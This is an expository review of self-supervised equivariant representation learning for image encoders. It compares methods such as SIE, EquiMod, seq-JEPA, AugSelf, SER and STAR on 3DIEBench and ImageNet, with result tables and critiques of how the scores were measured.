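Photographs rarely come with a record of the camera angle or the colour of the lighting, so it is hard to measure how much of this information an encoder has kept. Rendered images come with both, because the rendering program takes them as inputs. *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations* (Garrido, Najman and LeCun, 2023) introduced 3DIEBench, a benchmark of rendered images on which researchers can score the same frozen encoder for identifying an object and recovering its rotation and the colours of the scene.

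The dataset contains 50 images of each of 52,472 three-dimensional models, more than 2.5 million images in all. The models span 55 classes, such as cars and tables. Each image has a new random rotation, floor hue, light hue and light position. The three rotation angles each range from −90° to 90°, because a wider range can make the task nearly impossible. The light position varies so that an object's shadow does not reveal its pose. Garrido and colleagues trained on 80% of the objects and tested on the rest.

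A training pair is two pictures of the same object. An invariant method such as SimCLR or VICReg matches them directly, so it learns to ignore rotation, both hues and the position of the light. An equivariant method also receives the rotation g from the first picture to the second, and sometimes the change in hue.

After training, a linear classifier identifies objects from the frozen features. A small three-layer network predicts the rotation between two pictures of one object from their features, and a linear regressor predicts the hues from the features of such a pair. Because the colour test is linear, it may miss hue information that the encoder stores nonlinearly.

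### How SIE follows a rotation

Garrido and colleagues also introduced a method, SIE (Split Invariant Equivariant), which gives each half of the representation a different job:

1. The encoder, a ResNet-18, turns each picture into 512 numbers. The first 256 form the invariant half and the last 256 the equivariant half.
2. A separate projector processes each half, so no information passes between them after the split.
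3. One loss pulls the two invariant embeddings together, as in VICReg.
4. A predictor transforms the first picture's equivariant embedding according to g, and a second loss pulls the result towards the second picture's equivariant embedding.
5. VICReg's variance and covariance terms act on both halves joined together, which discourages the halves from storing the same thing.

The loss in step 4 is ‖W(g)z − z′‖², where z and z′ are the two equivariant embeddings and W(g) is a matrix that depends on the rotation. Training could make W(g) the identity matrix. Step 4 would then impose the same requirement as step 3, and the whole representation would become invariant.

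SIE guards against this with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It describes a rotation by a quaternion, a set of four numbers g₁ to g₄, and computes

W(g) = g₁W₁ + g₂W₂ + g₃W₃ + g₄W₄,

where W₁ to W₄ are learned matrices. The formula has no constant term. With one, training could set the constant to the identity and the other four matrices to zero, and the rotation would drop out.

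Rotation in a plane shows why the formula works. cos θ and sin θ describe a rotation by the angle θ, so the predictor is W = cos θ·W₁ + sin θ·W₂. For W to leave embeddings unchanged at both 0° and 90°, W₁ and W₂ must both be the identity. But W then multiplies every embedding by 1.41 at 45°, so no choice of W₁ and W₂ leaves embeddings unchanged at every angle. If W₁ is the identity and W₂ is a quarter turn, W is exactly a rotation by θ, and the embeddings can rotate with the object.

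Garrido and colleagues found that SIE's rotation R² was 0.73 with the hypernetwork, compared with 0.38 with an ordinary linear or four-layer predictor. Even with the hypernetwork, some runs fell back to behaving like VICReg without an extra term that keeps the predictor's outputs varied.

### EquiMod, SEN and predictors that do nothing

*EquiMod* keeps the base method's invariance loss and adds a second projector. A predictor uses the embedding of the unaltered image and the augmentation's settings to predict the embedding of the altered view. A contrastive loss compares this prediction with the true embedding and with those of other images. Both losses use all of the encoder's features.

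The predictor is a single linear layer followed by normalisation. It computes Az + Bt, where z is the embedding, t encodes the settings, and A and B are learned matrices. The paper acknowledges that training may settle on the identity, with A = I and B = 0. On photographs, its predictor responded to colour jitter and crops but hardly to flips or greyscale. On 3DIEBench, Garrido and colleagues found that a predictor of this type had zero weights for the rotation and was otherwise close to the identity.

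Even when B is not zero, the term Bt moves the embedding of every image by the same amount. That may be adequate for a change of hue, which adds a fixed quantity whatever the starting hue. It works poorly for rotation, because the effect of turning a car by 30° depends on which way the car was facing. This could be why EquiMod, which Garrido and colleagues trained to follow both factors, reached a colour R² of 0.91 but a rotation R² of only 0.49.

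*Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (Park, Biza and colleagues, 2022) presents the symmetric embedding network (SEN), which is designed to predict the results of actions. In one experiment, the network takes a picture of a teapot and outputs a rotation matrix. The model multiplies this matrix by the known rotation, and the loss pulls the product towards the matrix for the next picture and pushes it away from the matrix for a randomly chosen picture. There is no invariance loss, and training cannot remove the multiplication.

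The "SEN" in 3DIEBench comparisons is a modified version of the original. Garrido and colleagues replaced its loss with SimCLR's and its fixed multiplication with a linear predictor like EquiMod's. This version had a rotation R² of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for EquiMod and 0.50 for plain SimCLR. Using the hypernetwork as the predictor instead raised R² to 0.60 for both SEN and EquiMod, and EquiMod's classification accuracy stayed at 87.19%.

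A stricter test applies the learned operation itself. The experimenter gives the predictor one picture's embedding and a rotation, then checks which of the object's 50 pictures has the embedding nearest to the prediction. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. SIE was right 30% of the time, while EquiMod and SEN were right 5% of the time, even with the hypernetwork. EquiMod and SEN features contain a good deal of information about rotation but do not change with it by a usable rule, so they are sensitive to the augmentation without being equivariant. The gap between sensitivity and equivariance may be narrower than these figures suggest, since rotation has little effect on a nearest-neighbour search if it contributes little to the length of the embedding.

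### Two designs from 2025

Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari (2025), in *seq-JEPA*, replaced the pair with a short sequence of pictures. The encoder processes each picture separately. A transformer, a network that combines a series of vectors, then merges these features and the rotations from each picture to the next into one aggregate vector. A predictor uses this vector and one further rotation to estimate the features of a picture the model has not yet processed. The target features come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, as in BYOL.

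This loss has no separate invariance or equivariance term. The encoder keeps rotation information because the prediction depends on it, while the aggregate vector mostly loses it. When Ghaemi and colleagues tried to recover the rotation of individual pictures from the aggregate, the R² was 0.14.

*EquiCaps* (Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues, 2025) returns to a fixed multiplication. Its projector has 32 capsules, groups of units that each output the probability that some part or object is present and a 4 × 4 matrix describing its pose. For each training pair, the method multiplies the first picture's pose matrices by the known rotation and trains the results to be close to the second picture's matrices. The probabilities should be the same for both pictures. The method doesn't use a learned predictor to map one view to the other, so it has no predictor that could collapse to the identity.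 In the retrieval test, EquiCaps found the right picture 48% of the time.

### The scores side by side

Gupta and colleagues ran several of these methods as baselines for their own method, ContextSSL. The table combines their results with those of the two 2025 papers. A dash means either that the method receives no information about the change between views or that the colour score is missing.

| Tested by | Method | Trained to follow | Accuracy | Rotation R² | Colour R² |
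|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | SimCLR | – | 85.3% | 0.506 | 0.148 |
| | VICReg | – | 76.3% | 0.371 | 0.023 |
| | EquiMod | rotation and colour | 82.4% | 0.512 | 0.097 |
| | SEN | rotation | 81.5% | 0.633 | 0.055 |
| | SIE | rotation | 77.3% | 0.671 | 0.011 |
| | SIE | rotation and colour | 71.0% | 0.629 | 0.973 |
| Ghaemi and colleagues | SimCLR | – | 81.13% | 0.35 | – |
| | VICReg | – | 80.48% | 0.20 | – |
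| | EquiMod | rotation | 84.29% | 0.32 | – |
| | SIE | rotation | 77.49% | 0.58 | – |
| | seq-JEPA, one picture | rotation | 82.49% | 0.71 | – |
| | seq-JEPA, five pictures | rotation | 87.41% | 0.71 | – |
| | seq-JEPA, five pictures | rotation and colour | 79.31% | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Konstantinou and colleagues | SimCLR | – | 86.73% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| | VICReg | – | 84.28% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| | SIE | rotation | 82.94% | 0.73 | 0.07 |
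| | EquiCaps | rotation | 83.24% | 0.78 | 0.09 |

Rows from different teams are not comparable because their training setups differ. Gupta and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained for 1,000 epochs with 512 images per batch. Ghaemi and colleagues used the same number of epochs and batch size but started from scratch. Konstantinou and colleagues followed the original protocol of 2,000 epochs and 1,024 images per batch. VICReg's accuracy ranges from 76.3% to 84.3% across the three teams, which exceeds most of the differences between methods within one team's results.

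Two sets of scores need extra caution. Gupta and colleagues list EquiMod once as trained for rotation and once as trained for both rotation and colour, with identical scores. Two separate runs are unlikely to match exactly, and in Garrido and colleagues' experiments, training for both factors raised EquiMod's colour score to 0.91. The colour score of 0.097 that Gupta and colleagues report is therefore poor evidence that EquiMod cannot follow colour. SIE's scores in Konstantinou and colleagues' table match Garrido and colleagues' at every training length that both papers list, so they are not an independent check.

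The highest accuracy in the table, seq-JEPA's 87.41%, comes from a classifier that uses the aggregate of five pictures of the object, while the other methods' classifiers use one picture. On the encoder's features for a single picture, seq-JEPA scored 82.49%, below EquiMod in the same paper. A version trained with a single picture in the sequence scored 84.88% on this fairer test, with a rotation R² of 0.65.

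### Rotation in encoders trained to ignore it

SimCLR trains on pairs that differ in rotation, and its loss does not reward encoding this difference, yet Garrido and colleagues recovered rotation from its encoder with an R² of 0.50. The R² was 0.41 for VICReg and 0.76 for a supervised network trained only to predict rotation. The projector accounts for much of the rotation information that survives in the encoder, since R² fell to 0.23 at the projector's output for both invariant methods.

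That R² of 0.23 probably means that no rotation information is left. Over pairs drawn from this dataset's range of angles, the first number of the quaternion averages about 0.53 and the other three average zero. A regressor that ignores the images and always predicts these averages should score 0. It does if R² is calculated by comparing each number with its own mean, but it scores about 0.23 if all four are compared with one shared mean. SIE's invariant half also scored 0.23, and Konstantinou and colleagues measured 0.24 at the projector output of each of five methods. SimCLR's encoder scores about halfway between this floor and the network trained with labels.

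A difference in formula would also explain why Ghaemi and colleagues report lower rotation scores than other teams for the same methods. If they used separate means, a score of r on their scale equals 1 − 0.77(1 − r) on the other. SimCLR's score then rises from 0.35 to 0.50, EquiMod's from 0.32 to 0.48 and SIE's from 0.58 to 0.68, all close to the other teams' results. The same conversion raises seq-JEPA's score from 0.71 to about 0.78, level with EquiCaps, although seq-JEPA appears to be behind in the table.

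### Each method against its own base

In Gupta and colleagues' results, SIE trained for both rotation and colour is 14.3 points less accurate than SimCLR. SIE's additions account for only 5.3 points of that gap, because SIE builds on VICReg, which is itself 9.0 points less accurate than SimCLR. EquiMod builds on SimCLR. The next table compares each method with the one it builds on, giving the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in rotation R².

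| Method and base | Garrido and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Ghaemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiMod (rotation) against SimCLR | +0.5, −0.03 | −2.9, +0.01 | +3.2, −0.03 |
| SIE (rotation) against VICReg | −1.8, +0.32 | +1.0, +0.30 | −3.0, +0.38 |
| SIE (rotation and colour) against VICReg | −3.8, +0.26 | −5.3, +0.26 | −5.1, +0.26 |

EquiMod's original form gained no rotation information, so it provides little evidence about a trade-off between rotation information and accuracy. SIE gained a lot of rotation information in all three experiments, with small changes in accuracy that were positive in some and negative in others. Accuracy fell every time only when SIE also had to follow colour.

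Several results show that an encoder can keep rotation information with almost no loss of accuracy. VICReg alone reached 84.74% accuracy and a rotation score of 0.41. Adding EquiMod's two-projector arrangement and the hypernetwork, but not SIE's split, raised the rotation score to 0.67 and lowered accuracy to 84.10%. Splitting the representation as well raised the rotation score only to 0.73 and lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points.

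AugSelf, the simplest method, adds a small network to SimCLR that predicts the rotation between two pictures. Garrido and colleagues measured a rotation R² of 0.75 and a loss of 1.6 points of accuracy; Konstantinou and colleagues measured the same R² and a gain of 0.7 points. The small changes in accuracy are more informative than the high R², which is expected because AugSelf trains on the same task as the rotation test. AugSelf gives no rule for how the features change, so it suits reading off an object's pose but not predicting the features of a turned object.

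Controlled comparisons within the newer methods agree. When Ghaemi and colleagues trained seq-JEPA without giving it the rotations, its rotation R² dropped from 0.71 to 0.29. Its accuracy from five pictures was 87.36% without the rotations and 87.41% with them, a difference far smaller than the spread between training runs. Its accuracy from one picture was slightly higher with the rotations. In EquiCaps, adding invariance losses to the equivariance loss raised accuracy from 81.68% to 83.24% and left rotation R² at 0.78.

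Giving up invariance altogether lowers accuracy much more. Garrido and colleagues also trained SimCLR on pairs that shared the same pose and colours and differed only by ordinary image augmentations. Accuracy fell from 86.73% to 71.21%. The colour score rose from 0.30 to 0.83, but the rotation score rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. Matching different views of an object clearly helps the encoder learn to recognise it, although training on same-pose pairs also removed the variety that comes from seeing two poses at once.

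### Why hue costs more than pose

Gupta and colleagues trained SIE to follow one factor at a time. It reached 77.3% accuracy when following rotation alone and 70.3% when following colour alone. The corresponding figures for SEN were 81.5% and 77.6%, so both methods were less accurate when following colour.

Ghaemi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Wang, Hu and colleagues' theory of explaining-away. In this theory, predicting a transformation teaches an encoder about classes only if knowing the class helps the prediction. Knowing that an object is a car helps predict how far it has turned. Garrido and colleagues make a similar point about SIE, whose equivariant half alone was enough to classify objects with 80.32% accuracy. But the hues of the floor and the lamp are random for every picture, so knowing the class does not help predict them. On this view, an encoder that must store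 these hues has less room for information about the class.

The explanation accounts well for the absence of a benefit, but lack of room is a less convincing reason for the loss. Two hues should not take up much space in a vector of 512 numbers. When Garrido and colleagues trained AugSelf to predict colour as well as rotation, its colour R² rose from 0.12 to 0.98, its rotation R² stayed at 0.75 and its accuracy went from 85.11% to 85.34%. EquiMod with the hypernetwork reached a colour R² of 0.97 and lost 0.7 points of accuracy. For seq-JEPA, however, tracking colour as well as rotation lowered single-picture accuracy from 82.49% to 74.88% and rotation R² from 0.71 to 0.52.

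The drop in performance therefore seems to depend more on how a method trains the encoder to keep hue than on whether the features contain hue. Gupta and colleagues also more than doubled the weight of SIE's equivariance loss when training it for both factors, which may explain part of its fall from 77.3% to 71.0%.

### From renderings to photographs

3DIEBench varies the colours of the floor and the lamp. An object's own colour is the same in all 50 of its images, so even a perfectly invariant encoder can retain it. No score on the benchmark measures whether an encoder does, though a flower classifier would need that information. The floor and lamp hues are random, so they don't correlate with object class as colours often do in photographs.

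The methods also depend on knowing g. A rendering program supplies the exact rotation between two pictures, but two photographs of a dog don't come with that information. The benchmark also has no clutter or scenes with several objects. The test objects are new, but their rotations come from the same range as in training. When Garrido and colleagues used SIE's predictor to turn objects through a full circle, it worked reasonably well for a table. For a car, it kept retrieving pictures at the largest angle that could have occurred in training.

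Making the benchmark slightly more realistic has already changed the ranking. Konstantinou and colleagues rendered the same objects again with random shifts in position as well as rotations. SIE's rotation R² was then 0.45, close to VICReg's 0.39, while AugSelf still scored 0.69 and EquiCaps 0.73. Including the shifts in the transformation information given to SIE during training raised its rotation score only to 0.48. SIE's advantage also shrank on the original benchmark when they replaced the ResNet-18 with a small vision transformer and kept the other settings the same. SIE then scored 0.39 and EquiCaps 0.71.

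Wang, Quercia and colleagues (2025) trained SIE on ImageNet photographs in *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation*, applying rotations, shifts, blur and colour changes to the flat image. When trained on rotation alone, SIE recovered it with an R² of 0.990. When trained on all the changes together, it recovered shifts at 0.925 but rotation at only 0.331 and blur at 0.211. The R² for colour stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 whichever change SIE was trained on, so the difficulty with hue on 3DIEBench did not reappear in this setting.

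Their own method imposes a looser constraint than a fixed rule. Part of the representation must let a simple decoder redraw the image partway through a transformation, such as at 10° and 20° of a 30° turn. When rotation was the only change to redraw and the usual augmentations were kept, the method recovered all four factors with an R² above 0.92. Keeping several factors at once is therefore possible on photographs, and SIE's difficulty with it is a limitation of SIE. But rotating a flat photograph of a chair does not show the side the camera missed, so this experiment leaves out the change of viewpoint that makes rotation hard in 3DIEBench.

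## Adding equivariance on natural images: gains, losses and where in the network

Researchers know exactly how a photograph was transformed only when they applied the transformation themselves. Methods that add equivariance on natural images therefore use the augmentation settings, such as the angle of a rotation or the position of a crop. Most keep the usual invariance loss and add a second loss that trains the encoder to retain this information.

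### Predicting a quarter turn

Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, added rotation prediction to existing methods such as SimCLR and called the result E-SSL. The training code takes a small crop of each image and makes four copies, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. A small network p on top of the encoder f then has to name the turn. The total loss is

L = L_SSL − λ · mean log P(r | p(f(x_r))),

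where L_SSL is the loss of the base method, x_r is the copy with turn r, and P is the probability that p assigns to the correct turn. The weight λ is 0.4 for SimCLR. The extra copies add about 20% to the training time.

They chose quarter turns after comparing several transformations on CIFAR-10. Starting from SimCLR with crops as its only augmentation, they either added one more transformation to the augmentations, which encouraged invariance to it, or trained the model to predict it, which encouraged sensitivity. Sensitivity to quarter turns, vertical flips, a four-piece jigsaw, blur or colour inversion gave better features. For horizontal flips and greyscale, invariance helped and sensitivity did harm.

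The result for horizontal flips fits the explaining-away theory. Blur and colour inversion fit less well. Predicting them helped when added to SimCLR, but a network that Wang and colleagues trained only to predict them learned little about objects.

With the full set of augmentations, rotation prediction raised SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 94.1%. Using rotation as an ordinary augmentation instead lowered it to 86.3%. On ImageNet, rotation prediction raised accuracy after 100 epochs of training by 1.0 point for SimCLR, 0.5 for SimSiam and 1.3 for Barlow Twins. With 800 epochs of training, it raised SimCLR's accuracy from 71.9% to 72.5%.

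These gains aren't evidence that E-SSL repairs a task mismatch, because an object's name doesn't depend on its orientation. The same applies to a test on photonic crystals, patterned materials that control light, in which models predicted a physical property that stays the same when the pattern shifts. The model trained to be sensitive to shifts still had the lowest error, 0.974%, compared with 0.987% for SimCLR and 0.999% for SimCLR trained to ignore shifts. The differences are close to the size of the error bars, but they suggest that training a model to predict a transformation can help even on a task where the correct answer doesn't depend on that transformation.

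### Predicting the difference between two views

In the same year, Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, proposed AugSelf to retain information that a later task might need. A small network receives the encoder's features for both views and predicts the difference between their augmentation settings. If the code set brightness to 0.9 of its range in one view and 0.4 in the other, the correct answer is 0.5. For crops, the settings are four numbers that give the centre and size of the box. The total loss is

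L = L_SSL + λ Σₐ ‖φₐ(f(v₁), f(v₂)) − (ω₁ᵃ − ω₂ᵃ)‖²,

where a runs over the chosen augmentations, ωᵃ holds the settings for a view and φₐ is the small network. By default, AugSelf predicts only crops and colour changes.

AugSelf trains the encoder to keep colour information, while the base method trains the network to ignore it. The two objectives are compatible because AugSelf uses the encoder's features directly, and the projector can discard colour before the base method compares the views.

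The clearest test used SimSiam with a ResNet-18 trained on STL10, a set of small photographs. The table gives linear-probe accuracy.

| Settings predicted | STL10, objects | Flowers | Food | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.19% | 59.19% | 33.99% | 39.15% |
| Crop | 85.98% | 62.05% | 35.68% | 43.21% |
| Colour | 85.55% | 71.08% | 40.32% | 43.56% |
| Crop and colour | 85.70% | 72.18% | 41.58% | 45.67% |

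Predicting colour settings raised flower accuracy by almost 12 points and left object accuracy nearly unchanged. Task mismatch would produce this pattern, because identifying flower species depends more on colour than identifying STL10 classes does. The features also retained more colour information in a direct test, where a linear classifier had to identify which of six orders the red, green and blue channels were in. AugSelf raised the classifier's accuracy from 24.66% to 60.49%, while guessing would give 16.7%.

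The benefit for flowers was much smaller with a ResNet-50 trained on a hundred ImageNet classes, where accuracy rose from 88.06% to 90.70%. Zini and colleagues saw a similar change with resolution. Both changes may occur because sharper images reveal more shape and texture, so colour matters less. Across two base methods and 11 tasks, AugSelf improved all 22 results after training on STL10 and 20 after training on the ImageNet classes. The two exceptions were classifying car models with SimSiam and aircraft with MoCo-v2.

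Predicting crops also preserved information about position. When a linear model predicted the box around each bird in a photograph, AugSelf reduced the squared error by 27% for SimSiam and 12% for MoCo.

Some augmentation settings are not worth predicting. Lee and colleagues trained encoders to predict one kind of augmentation each, with no invariance loss. The encoder trained on flips scored 13.04% on flowers, half the 26.06% of an untrained network. It was also slightly worse than the untrained network on food, indoor scenes and pets. The encoder trained on colour settings scored 54.42% on flowers, not far behind SimSiam. This experiment and E-SSL's comparison both suggest that more sensitivity is not always better.

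### Soft Equivariance Regularization

E-SSL and AugSelf apply the additional loss to the encoder's final features. In March 2026, a different group, Lee and colleagues, proposed applying it earlier in the network. Their method, Soft Equivariance Regularization (SER), works with vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and keep one vector, or token, for each patch. An extra token, the class token, gathers information about the whole image. The main experiments use a ViT-S/16 encoder, which has 12 blocks of layers.

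One training step works as follows:

1. Split the batch. About 99% of the images receive the usual augmentations, including crops.
2. For the remaining 1%, replace crops with changes that have an inverse: quarter turns, horizontal flips and stretching or shrinking. Keep the usual colour changes and blur.
3. Run both views of these images through the first three blocks and take the patch tokens.
4. Rearrange the first view's tokens to match the second view. If the transformations were g₁ and g₂, the required change is g = g₂g₁⁻¹, which undoes the first and applies the second.
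5. Train each rearranged token to resemble the token at the same place in the second view.
6. Insert the class token, run the other nine blocks and apply the usual invariance loss to the whole batch.

Step 4 requires no learned predictor. Suppose an image has four patches, with tokens a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. A quarter turn clockwise puts c and a in the top row and d and b in the bottom row. The operation ρ(g) moves the tokens in exactly this way without changing their values. Resizing requires interpolating between neighbouring tokens, so the match is approximate.

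The loss in step 5 is a version of InfoNCE for patches. For location j in image i,

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(zᵢⱼ, z′ᵢⱼ)) / (exp(s(zᵢⱼ, z′ᵢⱼ)) + Σ exp(s(zᵢⱼ, u))) ].

Here z is the rearranged first view, z′ is the second view, and s is cosine similarity divided by the temperature. The sum runs over every patch token u from both views of the other images in this part of the batch. Averaging ℓ over all locations gives L_equiv, and the total is

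L = L_inv(99%) + L_inv(1%) + λL_equiv, with λ = 0.5.

Because ρ(g) only moves tokens, SER encourages dense features to move under a flip but keep their values. This preserves the positions of things in the image, but it favors individual token features that don't encode orientation. SER may therefore do little for tasks that require telling a left ear from a right one.

A probe for flips at the third block is consistent with this, identifying flipped images with 78.68% accuracy from SER's features and 85.66% from AugSelf's. At the final block, accuracy was higher for SER, at 75.95% compared with 62.68% for AugSelf, so the later blocks evidently extract information about flips from the arrangement of the tokens.

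### Moving the loss through the network

Lee and colleagues trained the encoder on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Their base method was MoCo-v3, a version of MoCo for vision transformers. They then changed the block at which the equivariance loss acts.

| Where the equivariance loss acts | ImageNet accuracy | Rotation score | Flip score | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (MoCo-v3) | 68.44% | 0.804 | 0.870 | 0.945 |
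| Layer 3 | 69.28% | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.945 |
| Layer 9 | 68.72% | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.957 |
| Layer 12 | 68.18% | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.957 |

As the loss moves deeper, the rotation score rises and accuracy falls. To compute the score, the experimenter processes an image and rearranges its final features as the rotation would. The experimenter then rotates the image itself, processes it, and takes the cosine similarity between the two results. In the report's notation, the score is the average of

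cos(ρ(t) f(x), f(t(x))),

which would be 1 for an encoder that follows the rule exactly.

A high score does not prove that features track position. An encoder that ignored rotation and gave every patch token in an image the same vector would score 1, because rearranging identical tokens changes nothing. SER's loss also permits this solution, since it compares each patch only with patches from other images. Some of the rise from 0.804 to 0.924 could come from tokens becoming more alike or less sensitive to rotation.

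The comparison with MoCo-v3 also overstates what the equivariance loss contributes, because SER changes the augmentations and inserts the class token later. A control with these changes but λ = 0 reached 68.82%. These changes therefore account for 0.38 points of the improvement at layer 3, and the equivariance loss for the other 0.46. Against this control, the loss made almost no difference at layer 9 (−0.10 points) and lowered accuracy by 0.64 points at layer 12. Results varied by less than 0.1 points between runs, so the decline at layer 12 is probably real. But the loss may not be responsible for all of it if the class token's entry point moved along with the loss, because inserting the token late lowers accuracy by itself.

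Other ablations raise doubts about why SER helps. It still reached 69.12% when resizing was its only geometric change, so equivariance to rotation and flips added at most 0.16 points. Raising the share of images without crops from 1% to 2%, or from about 20 to 41 images in a batch of 2,048, reduced accuracy to 68.30%, below plain MoCo-v3. If the code averages each invariance loss over its own part of the batch, these few images carry as much weight as all the others combined, which would make the method sensitive to their number.

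With the encoder frozen, SER raised average precision on COCO detection from 22.5 to 24.2. The relative improvement is larger than on ImageNet, which fits the method's purpose because detection depends on position. However, the detection experiment had no λ = 0 control, so the changed augmentations could account for some of the gain.

Robustness tests give weaker evidence that the benefit is specifically geometric. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.22 points across 14 kinds of disturbance in ImageNet-P. It rose by 1.21 points for rotation and 1.12 for Gaussian noise, which is not geometric. The two largest gains were 1.78 points for motion blur and 1.60 for resizing, and only resizing is geometric.

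### The earlier methods on equal terms

The number of views per image affects accuracy, so a method can look better just because it uses more views. Lee and colleagues reran several earlier methods on MoCo-v3 and recorded the number of views. These methods included STL (Self-supervised Transformation Learning), a 2024 method that learns to represent a transformation from a pair of images instead of using the augmentation settings. Lee and colleagues also moved the additional losses of AugSelf and EquiMod from the last layer to layer 3.

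| Added to MoCo-v3 | Full-size views | Loss at the last layer | Loss at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 68.44% | – |
| AugSelf | 2 | 67.55% | 68.23% |
| STL | 2 | 65.49% | – |
| SER | 2 | 68.18% | 69.28% |
| EquiMod | 3 | 68.95% | 69.51% |

With two views, AugSelf and STL both score below the MoCo-v3 baseline. Moving the loss to layer 3 improves all three methods tested there by 0.56 to 1.10 points, but AugSelf remains slightly below the baseline. EquiMod's scores are harder to interpret because there is no three-view MoCo-v3 to compare them with. The same is true of E-SSL, which reached 70.6% with two large and four small views. SER scored 71.56% with the same number of views.

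Keeping more information about the transformation did not guarantee better results. A probe on the final layer predicted rotation with 98.08% accuracy for STL and 96.59% for SER. Yet STL was well behind on ImageNet and scored 22.1 on COCO, slightly below MoCo-v3. AugSelf scored 19.7 on COCO.

AugSelf lowered accuracy here, but in 2021 it raised MoCo's accuracy on a hundred ImageNet classes from 81.0% to 82.4%. The earlier experiments used convolutional networks, smaller training sets and a loss weight chosen for them. The AugSelf loss may need different tuning for a vision transformer, or it may work better with the pooled features of a convolutional network. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between the methods, with MoCo-v3 scoring 73.83%, AugSelf 73.50%, STL 73.90% and SER 74.33%.

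### Redundant heads and expert routing

Methods such as EquiMod attach two projection heads to one encoder, one for invariance and one for equivariance. Jeon and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because the two jobs need much of the same information. They give the example of a photograph of the Moon in which a round shape could be a crater or a dome. A viewer who knows either the shape or the direction of the light can work out the other.

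Two separate heads must each learn this shared information. The heads are discarded after training, but the encoder learns from the gradients passed back through them, so this duplication could also affect the encoder. When Jeon and colleagues trained EquiMod without its invariance loss, it still retrieved pictures of the same kind of object, which supports the claim that the two heads learn overlapping information.

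Their method, STAR (Soft Task-Aware Routing), replaces the two heads with a pool of small networks called experts. Two routers decide how much each expert contributes to each job:

z_inv = Σₖ s_inv,k Eₖ(f(v)) and z_eq = Σₖ s_eq,k Eₖ(f(v)).

Eₖ is the kth expert. The weights s depend on the image and add up to 1 for each router. Both routers can give a high weight to an expert that is useful for both invariance and equivariance, so the model doesn't need a separate copy for each. In a model with eight experts, one served both, five served mainly invariance and two served mainly equivariance. A simpler version has one invariant head, one equivariant head and one shared head, and adds the shared head's output to the other two.

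The next table compares these methods with SimCLR as the base. The equivariance score measures how well a network can predict the augmented image's features from the original's features and the augmentation settings. Transfer accuracy is the average over 11 classification tasks with frozen features. CARE is an earlier method designed to make augmentations act as rotations of the representation space.

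| Method | Equivariance score, STL10 model | Accuracy on STL10 | Transfer from STL10 | Transfer from 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.74 | 85.24% | 45.55% | 68.42% |
| AugSelf | 0.92 | 85.99% | 48.92% | 69.24% |
| EquiMod | 0.91 | 87.01% | 49.54% | 69.72% |
| CARE | 0.97 | 79.86% | 48.68% | 57.51% |
| STAR, shared head | 0.93 | 86.75% | 51.46% | 70.90% |
| STAR, routing | 0.98 | 86.74% | 53.07% | 71.23% |

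STAR has the best transfer scores but is no better than EquiMod on the dataset used for training. The shared head provides 1.2 points of STAR's 1.5-point advantage over EquiMod after ImageNet training, and the routers add the rest. On Pascal VOC, a detection dataset, a frozen encoder scored 47.96 average precision with SimCLR, 48.52 with EquiMod and 48.85 with STAR. The last two differ by little more than the variation between runs.

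AugSelf improves on SimCLR in every column, so its success in 2021 extends beyond the original experiments. But STAR and AugSelf share an author and use similar networks and datasets, so this check is only partly independent.

The evidence that redundancy is the cause is less direct. STAR's experts had less correlated outputs than EquiMod's heads, and adding experts lowered the correlation and raised accuracy, but also made the projector larger. Jeon and colleagues also found that the corrections from different heads were less similar in STAR (cosine similarity 0.30) than in EquiMod (0.59). They take this as a sign of specialisation, but it could also mean that the two jobs pull the encoder in less similar directions.

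### Predictor capacity in Image World Models

The methods so far add equivariance to an invariance loss. *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning* (Garrido, Assran and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single prediction task and varies its difficulty for the predictor. The training code alters an image's colours and hides several blocks of patches. A predictor receives the encoder's features for the visible part and the settings needed to undo the colour changes, then predicts the unaltered image's features for the hidden patches. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the target features.

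The encoder can keep colour and still achieve a low loss if the predictor is powerful enough to work out what a colour change did. Otherwise, the encoder can lower the loss by discarding colour, so that the predictor doesn't have to predict it. A predictor that is too weak, or that doesn't receive the colour change's settings, should therefore lead to invariance.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how well the predictor estimates the features of an altered image. The experimenter ranks 256 altered versions by their similarity to the estimate, and the score is 1 if the correct version comes first and ¼ if it comes fourth. With the same augmentations, a 12-layer predictor scored 0.09 and an 18-layer predictor scored 0.79. Without the augmentation settings, the score was 0.00.

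Of the two main models, the nearly invariant one did better with a linear probe on ImageNet, scoring 74.5% against 67.5% for the equivariant one. When the researchers instead froze the encoder and fine-tuned the predictor to classify images, the equivariant model did better, scoring 83.3% against 81.3%. In segmentation on ADE20k, a set of scene photographs, the nearly invariant model led by 1.4 points when they fine-tuned the encoder, and the equivariant model led by 1.1 points when they fine-tuned the predictor.

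Garrido and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between how easily a classifier can extract information and how much there is to extract. Their other training runs make the relationship look much looser:

| Predictor | Augmentations | MRR | Linear probe | Fine-tuned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | Standard | 0.09 | 74.5% | 81.3% |
| 12 layers | Stronger colour jitter | 0.81 | 69.3% | 82.7% |
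| 18 layers | Blur, greyscale and solarisation only | 0.02 | 70.9% | 81.5% |
| 18 layers | Standard | 0.79 | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| 18 layers | Stronger colour jitter only | 0.83 | 69.2% | 83.3% |
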